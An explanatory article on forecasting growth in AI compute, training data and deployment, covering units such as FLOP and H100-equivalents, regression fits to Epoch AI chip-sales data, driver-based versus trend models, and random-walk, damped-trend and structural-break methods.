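# Forecasting the growth of AI compute, training data and deployment when experts dispute what drives it

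## What is being forecast, and what the experts dispute

Forecasts of AI growth estimate how much computing power will go to AI, how much data developers will train their models on, and how widely people and firms will use those models. These quantities have grown several-fold a year in the 2020s. At such rates, a small change in the assumed growth rate greatly changes the forecast for a few years out. Some forecasters expect the past rate to continue, while others expect shortages of money, electricity or customers to slow growth.

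### The quantities

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The model's *training compute* is the total FLOP this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

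Developers measure *training data* in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before a model processes it. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling the data at the same model size doubles the training compute, so a sensible forecast of either requires a view on the other.

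Training compute is a total number of operations, while the *compute stock* is the combined peak speed, in operations per second, of all the AI chips installed at a given time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, uses the H100-equivalent as its unit, named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads often run slower than these peak rates.

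*Compute additions* are the computing power of the chips sold or installed in a given period. The stock is the sum of all past additions, minus the chips owners have retired. (Epoch AI leaves out retirements because the last two years of sales outweigh everything older.) The size of the stock depends heavily on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start work. According to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running if chips take three months to go into service, and 12 million if they take six. The stock had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added in 2025.

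*Deployment*, meaning how much AI is in use, has no natural unit. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and a programmer who keeps several AI agents busy all day, and counting firms has the same problem. Counting tokens processed captures the intensity of use but treats a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from the most expensive. Revenue accounts for that difference, but it can fall when prices drop even as use rises. Companies also quote a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it rose steadily, the company booked between $2.3 billion and $7.5 billion that quarter, so reading the $30 billion as a year's income would be badly misleading.

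Which of these quantities matters depends on who is using the forecast. Electricity grid planners need to know how much power the stock of AI hardware will draw, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the current draw at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to that of New York state. Power use grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data-center power tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew about fourfold. A planner who assumed that power demand grows as fast as compute would build too much.

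The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators need to know how many models will cross that threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 publicly available models above the threshold in April 2025 and estimated, with 90% confidence, that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If an authority hires enough staff for 103 models and there are 306, it will have about a third of the staff it needs.

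Investors want to know what a chip will earn before it is obsolete. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reported that Michael Arougheti, who runs the asset manager Ares, declined to lend against chips because he did not know how to assess how quickly they lose value. That depends partly on how much new computing power becomes available. Forecasters of AI capability treat training compute as one of the main inputs to progress, so a forecast of what models will be able to do in 2030 usually includes a forecast of compute.

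### Growth factors, doubling times and the logarithmic scale

The *growth factor*, written g, is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. A quantity that goes from 10 to 25 in twelve months has g = 2.5, which a newspaper would report as growth of 150%. The *doubling time* T carries the same information in another form. After T months the quantity has been multiplied by g raised to the power T/12. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

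T = 12 ln 2 / ln g months.

Epoch AI finds that compute additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which gives a doubling time of T = 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. On its count, the compute stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which gives T = 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or about 7 months. This two-month difference leads to a large gap over four years, when an annual growth factor of 2.5 compounds to 39 and one of 3.3 compounds to 119.

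Additions and stock can grow at different rates only for a while. If additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, old chips would become a negligible part of the total and the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. When the stock is growing faster than additions, it is because additions surged earlier.

Forecasters plot such quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A constant growth factor g gives a straight line with slope log g, and a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. On an ordinary axis, anything that triples every year looks flat for a long time and then vertical, so readers cannot tell by eye whether growth has recently sped up or slowed.

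There is also a statistical reason to fit the logarithms, which is that errors in these data are roughly proportional to the quantity. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it, regardless of its size. Epoch's quarterly table lists about 0.3 million H100-equivalents of sales for 2022 and about 13 million for 2025. If an analyst fitted a curve to the raw numbers, a 3% error in the 2025 figure would be larger than all sales in 2022, and the early years would have almost no effect on the result. Fitting the logarithms gives a 10% error the same weight in any year.

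### Two ways to answer one question

How many times larger will the world's AI compute stock be in four years?

*Trend extrapolation* extends a past growth rate without modelling its causes. If the stock keeps growing by its average factor of 3.3 a year, it will be 119 times larger after four years. One can instead extend the growth in additions, which were 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Multiplying them by 2.5 each year gives additions of 33, 83, 208 and 521 million. Together with the original 20 million, that makes 866 million, or 43 times the starting stock. Both calculations extend measured trends, yet their results differ nearly threefold.

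A *driver-based model* projects each cause of growth separately and combines the results. The simplest version has two drivers, the money spent on chips and the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI observes that the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year and that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives annual additions of computing power that grow by a factor of 2.2 each year, and a total stock 29 times larger after four years. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for two thirds of the growth and better chips for one third. Forecasters can also use a driver-based model to examine scenarios that the trend line cannot represent, such as spending that levels off after 2027 while chips keep improving.

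| Assumption, end of 2025 to end of 2029 | Compute stock multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 3.3 times a year | 119 |
| Additions keep growing 2.5 times a year | 43 |
| Spending grows 70% a year, performance per dollar 30% | 29 |
| The same, but spending is level after 2027 | 15 |

The last row shows that computing power would keep growing even if investment slowed. With no growth in spending for two years, the stock still multiplies fifteenfold, because spending at the 2027 rate buys an enormous number of chips every year.

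Trend extrapolation deserves to be taken as seriously as driver-based modelling. It has few parts that a forecaster can adjust to reach a favoured answer, and some trends have continued even as their causes changed. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, kept doubling for decades while engineers replaced one manufacturing technique after another. But extrapolation gives no warning of a limit. A driver-based model can represent a limit, but it needs a growth rate for each driver, and modellers usually estimate those rates by extrapolating, which involves guesswork too.

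Kumar and Manning averaged two estimates of how fast compute for AI work was growing. Past training runs implied growth by a factor of 6.3 a year. Another forecaster combined annual growth in the number of chips (1.35), the efficiency of each chip (1.65) and the share of that capacity going to AI work (1.5) to get a factor of 3.4. Over four years, those rates compound to about 1,600 and 134, a twelvefold difference. Kumar and Manning gave the driver-based estimate three times the weight of the historical one, which yields 4.1 a year. They acknowledged that this weighting was subjective, and their paper also shows results under other weightings.

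### Three disputes

Much of the argument about AI growth mixes up three disagreements that call for different evidence.

One kind of dispute concerns *measurement*, or what the past growth rate was. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a single year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, because the first figure also reflects improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Better data can settle some of these disputes, and others end once the parties notice that they have been measuring different things.

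Another concerns *mechanism*, or what caused the growth. ChatGPT set off the investment boom, but Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves open how much of the growth their demand explains. If ordinary cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and videos account for the rest, a bad year for chatbots would slow growth less than many people suppose. The two-driver model above implies that additions grow by a factor of 2.2 a year, but Epoch's estimate for 2025 was 2.7, so something besides the big cloud companies' total spending and the price of chips also contributed.

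The hardest dispute is over whether the causes of growth will last. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects data-center construction to slow, because sustaining this level of spending would require about $2 trillion of AI revenue by the early 2030s. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics thinks investors will keep paying for another couple of years. Even perfect knowledge of the past would not settle which of them is right. They may not disagree by much, since Zandi is unsure about the longer run. Much of the apparent dispute over whether growth will continue is about the year in which it will slow.

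The market news of November 2026 showed the same pattern. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, described itself as "largely sold out through 2027", and Oracle was renewing expiring contracts at a 20% premium, Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. In the same month the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2029 by 41%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. More than 30 bankers, fund managers and private-equity executives had told Bloomberg that money for data centers was much harder to raise than a few months before, Infobae noted. Yet the largest technology companies had already sold $296 billion of bonds that year, more than Goldman Sachs had expected for the full year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*.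 The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. These reports are consistent, because a customer who has reserved chips for 2027 has promised nothing about 2029, while a lender whose loan falls due in 2031 has to care about 2029. The sold-out order books are good evidence that demand exceeds supply now, and they bear on the next year or so of any forecast, but they are weak evidence for the later years, when the rows of the table above diverge.

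## Fitting a growth rate to past data

Both trend extrapolation and driver-based models start from growth rates estimated from past data. Estimating a rate takes only a few lines of code. Published rates differ mainly because analysts make different choices about what to measure, which chips or AI models to include, what period to cover, and which unit to use.

### The regression

Epoch AI's chip sales table gives an estimate of the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. Write A for a quarter's sales and t for time in years. If sales grow by a constant factor g, then A = A₀ × gᵗ, and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

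ln A = ln A₀ + t ln g.

Actual sales scatter around any such line. Least-squares regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄) ln A / Σ (t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the middle of the window, and the growth factor is e raised to the power b. Because of the term t − t̄, quarters near the ends of the window affect the slope much more than quarters in the middle. The standard error of the slope is s / √Σ (t − t̄)², where s is the typical distance of a point from the line. With about 15 points, a 90% interval extends roughly 1.8 standard errors to either side.

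Epoch AI used this regression to estimate growth by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months. Epoch presents this as growth in total computing capacity, although the regression used the chips sold in each quarter. Its figure of 2.5 a year since 2024 also describes quarterly sales, so the two rates differ largely because they cover different periods.

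Refitting the January 2026 version of the table in several ways shows how much such choices matter. Sales were about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022, 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarters and makers in the fit | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| All 16 quarters, including the incomplete first and last | 3.4 |
| The 14 complete quarters, Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9 |
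| The same 14 quarters, Nvidia and Google only | 3.6 |
| Q2 2022 to Q4 2023 | 4.4 |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7 |

In that version, the entries for the last quarter of 2025 stop in late October for Nvidia and early November for Google, so sales appear to fall sharply. Dropping the two incomplete quarters raises the growth factor from 3.4 to 3.9. Epoch's published value is close to 3.4, which suggests that Epoch included them.

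The choice of chipmakers has a smaller effect. Nvidia's figures begin in 2022, Google's late that year, and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only in 2024. Epoch expects little distortion because the companies added later accounted for less than 10% of production as of early 2024. That is about right as a share of all chips recorded up to then, but the regression uses quarterly sales, and these companies made up one-fourth of sales in the first quarter they appear. Some of their entries are also rough. Huawei's are identical in all four quarters of 2024, and Epoch warns readers not to take their error ranges too literally.

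The standard error doesn't account for any of this. It measures how much the slope would vary if the same steady growth had come with different random scatter. For the 14 complete quarters it gives a 90% interval of 3.5 to 4.3, but the first half of that period gives a slope of 4.4 and the second half 2.7, both outside the interval. The deviations from the line also follow a pattern. Sales were below it for the three quarters to early 2023, above it for the next eight, and below it again for the last two. Neighbouring deviations have a correlation of about 0.5, which by a standard approximation makes the true standard error about 1.7 times the computed one. Even this corrected figure is valid only if the growth rate was constant over the whole period.

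The growth rate probably wasn't constant. Epoch AI estimates that additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch's interval for the longer window runs from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, which compounds over four years to between 53-fold and 283-fold, with a central estimate of 119-fold. The recent rate compounds to only 39-fold, below the entire range implied by the standard error.

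A shorter window leaves out the surge but gives a less precise slope. With the same scatter, halving the number of quarters almost triples the standard error. This is why Epoch cannot tell whether additions have slowed further since 2024. It sees some evidence of a slowdown, but this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) credited part of the 2.5-fold growth to Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs and whose shipments of computing power had doubled in a single quarter. For extrapolation, 2.5 is the better starting point, because using 3.3 assumes that something like the 2023 surge will keep recurring.

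The newest figures are also the most likely to be revised. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a stock of more than 15 million that January, while Epoch's later count for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Companies publish their accounts months after the chips ship, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists another update to the sales database on 24 November 2026. Because the last few points strongly affect the slope, a forecaster should note which version of the data a fit used.

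### From additions to stock

The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, S, plus the year's additions, A, minus the chips retired, R. Dividing by S gives the growth factor of the stock:

(S + A − R) / S = 1 + A/S − R/S.

The stock's growth rate is therefore additions minus retirements, divided by the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Additions that year came to about 13.3 million H100-equivalents, twice the opening stock of 6.7 million.

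When growth in additions slows, the ratio A/S falls gradually, because the stock is still small from earlier years when buyers bought less. Suppose stock and additions have both been growing sixfold a year. The latest year's additions then make up five sixths of the stock. If additions now grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the next year's are 2.5 × 5/6, or about 2.1 times the stock, and the stock multiplies by 3.1. In the following two years it multiplies by 2.7 and 2.6. Someone who tracked only the stock would see a slowdown spread over three years, although growth in additions dropped in a single year.

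For the stock to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, additions in 2026 would have to be 46 million H100-equivalents, or 2.3 times the opening stock of 20 million. That is about 3.5 times the additions of 2025, whereas measured growth in additions is about 2.5-fold a year. The 119-fold forecast therefore depends on purchases accelerating again. If additions instead stayed at 13.3 million a year, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year and 40% in the second.

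Chip retirements hardly matter at present growth rates. If owners scrapped every chip after four years, and sales had long been growing 3.3-fold a year, scrapped chips would make up less than 1% of all chips ever sold. If sales had instead been growing 30% a year, the share would be 35%. The fit to past data can therefore leave out retirements, but a forecast in which growth slows sharply must include a retirement rate.

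### Samples and units

Several other published rates measure something other than the growth of the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's series for Nvidia alone shows installed computing power growing about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. That period includes the calmer years before ChatGPT, and the series leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, which happens to match the doubling time of chip sales since 2024. But its sample was more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started up, and together they held only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. A forecast of the largest machine can use that rate, but applying it to the world total assumes that the other 80% or more of capacity grew equally fast.

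Units cause similar confusion because different units give different growth rates. Since August 2024 the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The record power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's separate figures. If the record-holding sites are broadly the same, computing power per watt improved by about 40% a year. Over the two years to the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew 9.5-fold in gigawatts but 16.5-fold in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips can also grow at a different rate from their total computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power, because the mix had shifted to more powerful models.

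### Capacity to run agents

The choice of unit matters most for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. An AI agent on a long task builds up a long context, which is the text it has read and written so far. The chips must keep a processed copy of this context in memory and consult it for every new token. The size and speed of the memory and of the links between chips can then limit the work more than arithmetic does. The H100-equivalent is based on peak FLOP per second, which measures only arithmetic speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore built an Inference Performance Index for Epoch that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

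Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and the chip sales data to compare all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. This gave the growth factors of 4.6 for agentic capacity and 2.6 for peak 8-bit compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account of the study, gives the details. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has a context of 262,000 tokens, already processed and stored, and the model adds about 1,000 new ones. The 90% interval for the growth factor of agentic capacity is 4.2 to 5.1, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the makers shipped.

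Li's model rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200 on this workload, while Epoch's sales table counts the same generation of chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents and the H200 as one. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity as measured by the index, but 50% of its peak compute. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of the inference capacity.

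The index describes what the hardware could do, without allowing for immature software. Epoch compared the model with the measured performance of a GB300 running Kimi K3, an open-weight language model, and found that the chip delivered about half the predicted throughput. The growth factor would be unaffected if all chips fell short by half. But if older chips, with better-tuned software, reached three quarters of their predicted throughput while Blackwell reached half, the growth factor for the year would be between 3.5 and 4.6, depending on how much of the earlier capacity was already Blackwell. The 90% interval covers neither this possibility nor the choice of workload. The new chips' advantage would probably shrink with short contexts.

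Epoch expects slower growth from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year before, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must slow towards the same rate, by the stock-flow relation. Hardware gains are also getting smaller. In Li's model, the gain per chip is about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

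### One series for many kinds of chip

Some hardware specialists would stop using a single FLOP series. Training and inference typically use 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, and sometimes as little as 10%, so a series based on peak speed greatly overstates the computing actually done. Chip designs are also diverging. Nvidia's and Google's main AI chips fetch data from separate memory modules, whereas Groq's and Cerebras's chips hold their working data on the processor itself, so one operation may accomplish a different amount of useful work. These specialists think forecasters should model each family of chips separately, with its own bottlenecks, because the trend in one design's peak speeds is a poor guide to the designs that succeed it.

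The criticism is valid for levels of computing power but matters less for growth rates, which are affected only by changes in the gap between peak and actual speed. If utilization rose from 35% to 50% over four years, useful computing would grow about 9% a year faster than peak computing. That is a modest error compared with growth of 150% a year. The newer designs are also still a small part of the total, since Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. Every replacement for FLOP requires someone to choose a workload. A context of 262,000 tokens is reasonable for 2026 but would have been meaningless in 2020, when GPT-3 could handle about 2,000, so an index based on it cannot cover a long history.

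It makes sense to keep the FLOP series for total hardware and comparisons across many years, and to use a workload index for questions about deployment. Epoch AI took the second approach when it examined whether AI companies would soon run short of computing power. It modelled serving one model, Kimi K2.6, and concluded that a shortage was likely soon on current trends, especially for long-context tasks.

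### Estimates of training compute since 2018

Training compute has the longest record of published growth estimates, and they have changed a good deal. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, plotted the largest training runs since 2012 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. Their sample was small. It began just as researchers discovered that neural networks improved when trained on graphics chips, and it ended with DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which had used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time.

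In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analysed more than a hundred notable systems. They found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, or grew about fourfold a year. They treated very large models from about 2015 onwards as a separate group, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. Most of the change from the 2018 figure came from the longer window and the separate treatment of the largest models, and little came from new facts about the years that Amodei and Hernandez had covered.

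By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates, and it fitted the trend to several samples. Epoch counted a model as notable if, for instance, the model was highly cited, set a record on a recognized benchmark or had many users. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Sample | Window | Growth factor per year (90% interval) |
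|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) |

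Including two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the recent frontier growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3. Both lie so far above the trend that they make growth look faster before them and slower after them. DeepMind spent most of the compute for both on simulating games to generate training data, and Epoch left them out of its preferred estimate as untypical of modern AI. That choice is defensible, but it is a judgement that can't be derived from the statistics.

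A fitted rate can also mislead if it includes a period of catch-up. The rate of 9.5 a year in the language-model rows is accurate for that sample, but language models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Once they reached the frontier in about 2020, growth slowed to around 5 a year, so extrapolating the 9.5 from there would have overestimated growth.

To test whether the growth rate had changed, Epoch compared a straight line on a logarithmic scale with a line that bends at some date, a line that jumps, and a curve with accelerating growth. It scored each on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings. The bent line scored better than the straight one in every resampling for frontier models, but in only 42% of them for all notable models. The slowdown at the frontier around 2018 therefore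 looks real, but its date and size are uncertain. For example, allowing a jump as well as a bend raises the estimate of later growth from 4.2x to 4.8x a year.

Epoch summarized the growth as four to five times a year and supported this with a check against known models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. From there, growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and five times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The check makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the growth rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. With only the data available when GPT-3 appeared, the candidate rates ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, and forecasts for GPT-4 would have differed by a factor of more than eight.

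Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles in just over five months.

Most leading developers no longer publish the training compute of their largest models, so the recent points are estimates too. Analysts multiply the number of chips by their speed, an assumed utilization and the length of the run, or they apply the six-FLOP rule to guesses about parameters and data. Random errors in these estimates add scatter and widen the interval, but an error shared by all the recent estimates biases the fitted growth rate without widening the interval. If analysts had underestimated every run in the last year of a five-year window by half, the fit would show compute growing by a factor of 5.0 a year instead of about 5.7. If a developer trains the world's largest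 model and discloses nothing, that model may be missing from the data, which would bias the measured growth of the frontier downwards.

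## Estimating how long a trend will last

Anyone who extends a fitted growth rate into the future has to decide how long it will hold. Several methods estimate this from past data alone. They treat growth as a process with a typical rate and a typical amount of random variation, and use these to calculate how quickly a forecast becomes unreliable. People who disagree about why AI compute grows can still use these methods, because none of them relies on a theory of the causes.

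### The random walk with drift

The regression line of the previous section treats every deviation as temporary. If chip sales are 30% above the line this year, the forecast has them falling back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead, in which each year's growth starts from wherever the last year ended. Write y for the natural logarithm of the quantity. Then

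y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where the drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An unusually good year raises all later values, because nothing pulls the series back.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. That average is just the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the points in between have no effect on it. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τσ². The estimate of the drift also has an error, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast repeats this error τ times, which adds τ²σ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

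σ²(τ + τ²/m).

A five-year forecast from five years of data has an error variance of 10σ², or a typical error of 3.2σ. With 20 years of data, the variance falls to 6.25σ² and the typical error to 2.5σ. Even with unlimited data, the typical error would be 2.2σ. Farmer and Lafond estimate σ at 0.24 for the cost of transistors, which gives a typical error of a factor of 2.1 with five years of data and 1.8 with 20 years.

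Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of products ranging from transistors to beer. They started with 66 series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. At every possible past date in each series, they estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. When Farmer and Lafond let 0.63 of each shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the real ones. This correction raises the five-year errors above from 3.2σ to 4.0σ and from 2.5σ to 3.3σ.

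AI series are far shorter than most of these. Epoch AI's chip sales table gives only three yearly growth factors for additions, roughly 6, 2.7 and 2.7. Their geometric mean is about 3.5, and their scatter gives σ ≈ 0.46. For additions in 2029, four years ahead, the typical error is a factor of four. Because three growth factors give only a rough estimate of σ, a 90% interval runs from about one sixtieth of the central forecast to sixty times it. The regression in the previous section gave an interval of little more than a factor of two either way for the same four years.

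The wider interval shows that three changes contain almost no information about their own variability, so the forecaster has to borrow σ from other series. It does not represent a belief about 2029. Quarterly data help to estimate σ but not the drift, which still depends on the first and last values of the same short period. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, with σ close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For something growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, that would make σ about 0.7, though this extrapolates beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their sample, and applies a relation for costs to quantities. They suspected that quantities are harder to forecast, since production seemed more likely than cost to deviate systematically from exponential growth.

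Adding a cause to the model does not necessarily shrink these errors. *Wright's law* predicts a product's cost from the total number made so far rather than from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with those from a plain time trend. In the vast majority of cases, the two sets of forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

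### Damped trends

The random walk puts a widening interval around a central forecast that keeps growing at the same rate for ever. A damped trend bends the central forecast as well. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiplied the trend by a constant φ in every future period. If y is the current level and b the current trend, the forecast h periods ahead is

y + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b.

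When φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged, and when φ is 0, the forecast is flat. For values in between, the forecast grows more and more slowly towards a ceiling of y + bφ/(1 − φ). The following results come from applying the formula to the logarithm of chip additions, with a starting growth factor of 2.5 a year.

| φ per year | Additions after four years, multiplied by | Eventual ceiling, multiplied by |
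|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39 | none |
| 0.9 | 17 | 3,800 |
| 0.8 | 8.7 | 39 |

Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. They hid the last observations of each series and forecast them. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with an ordinary linear trend. The two methods were nearly equal one or two periods ahead, but at 18 periods the error was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% with the linear trend. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* later concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. According to *Why the damped trend works*, procedures that choose a separate method for each series had not yet produced more accurate forecasts.

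The evidence applies less well to AI compute than those averages suggest. Much of the gain from damping came from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie broke down by type, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of those, and accuracy was about the same as without damping. Another system damped every series, and its forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong, with some extremely large errors. AI compute looks much more like the strongly trended yearly series. The competition also tested straight-line trends in the raw numbers, whereas the table above damps exponential growth. Gardner and McKenzie thought it was probably dangerous to extrapolate exponential growth automatically at all.

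McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, acknowledged that the original motivation for damping a trend did little to explain why or when it is the best approach. They supplied a rationale based on a model with randomly varying coefficients. This model reasonably describes an industry whose growth rate drifts over time, but it is a poor description if the growth rate shifts once and then stays constant.

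The chip data fit either description. In the sales table, additions grew by a factor of 4.4 a year up to the end of 2023 and 2.7 a year afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate fell by a third in the 21 months between the midpoints of those periods, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8 a year. If that decline continues, additions will be about nine times larger in four years and never more than 39 times larger. But if the rush of 2023 was a single event that has ended, damping the present rate counts the same slowdown twice.

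### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the growth rate or level of a series. If the growth rate on a logarithmic scale drops from a to b, a forecast that still uses a will be too high by (a − b)τ after τ years. More data from before the break only makes the forecaster more confident in the wrong rate.

The growth trend in AI training compute broke sharply around 2010. Compute doubled about every 21 months before deep learning and every six months from 2010, according to InfoQ's (2022) account of Sevilla and colleagues' data. A forecaster in 2010 with half a century of data would have expected compute to grow about 120-fold by 2022, whereas doubling every six months for those 12 years multiplies it by about 17 million.

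A one-time jump in level can distort an estimate of the growth rate. The very large models that Sevilla and colleagues treated separately used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend implied, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A hundredfold jump within a six-year window multiplies the random walk's estimate of the yearly growth factor by 2.2, even if growth was the same before and after the jump.

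A shorter window adds noise, so whether it is worth using depends on how likely a break in the trend is. Suppose growth slowed three years ago from 4x to 2.5x a year, and σ is 0.3. The table shows the factor by which a five-year forecast is typically off, with and without that break.

| Data used | No break | Break three years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Last 10 years | 2.3 | 6.3 |

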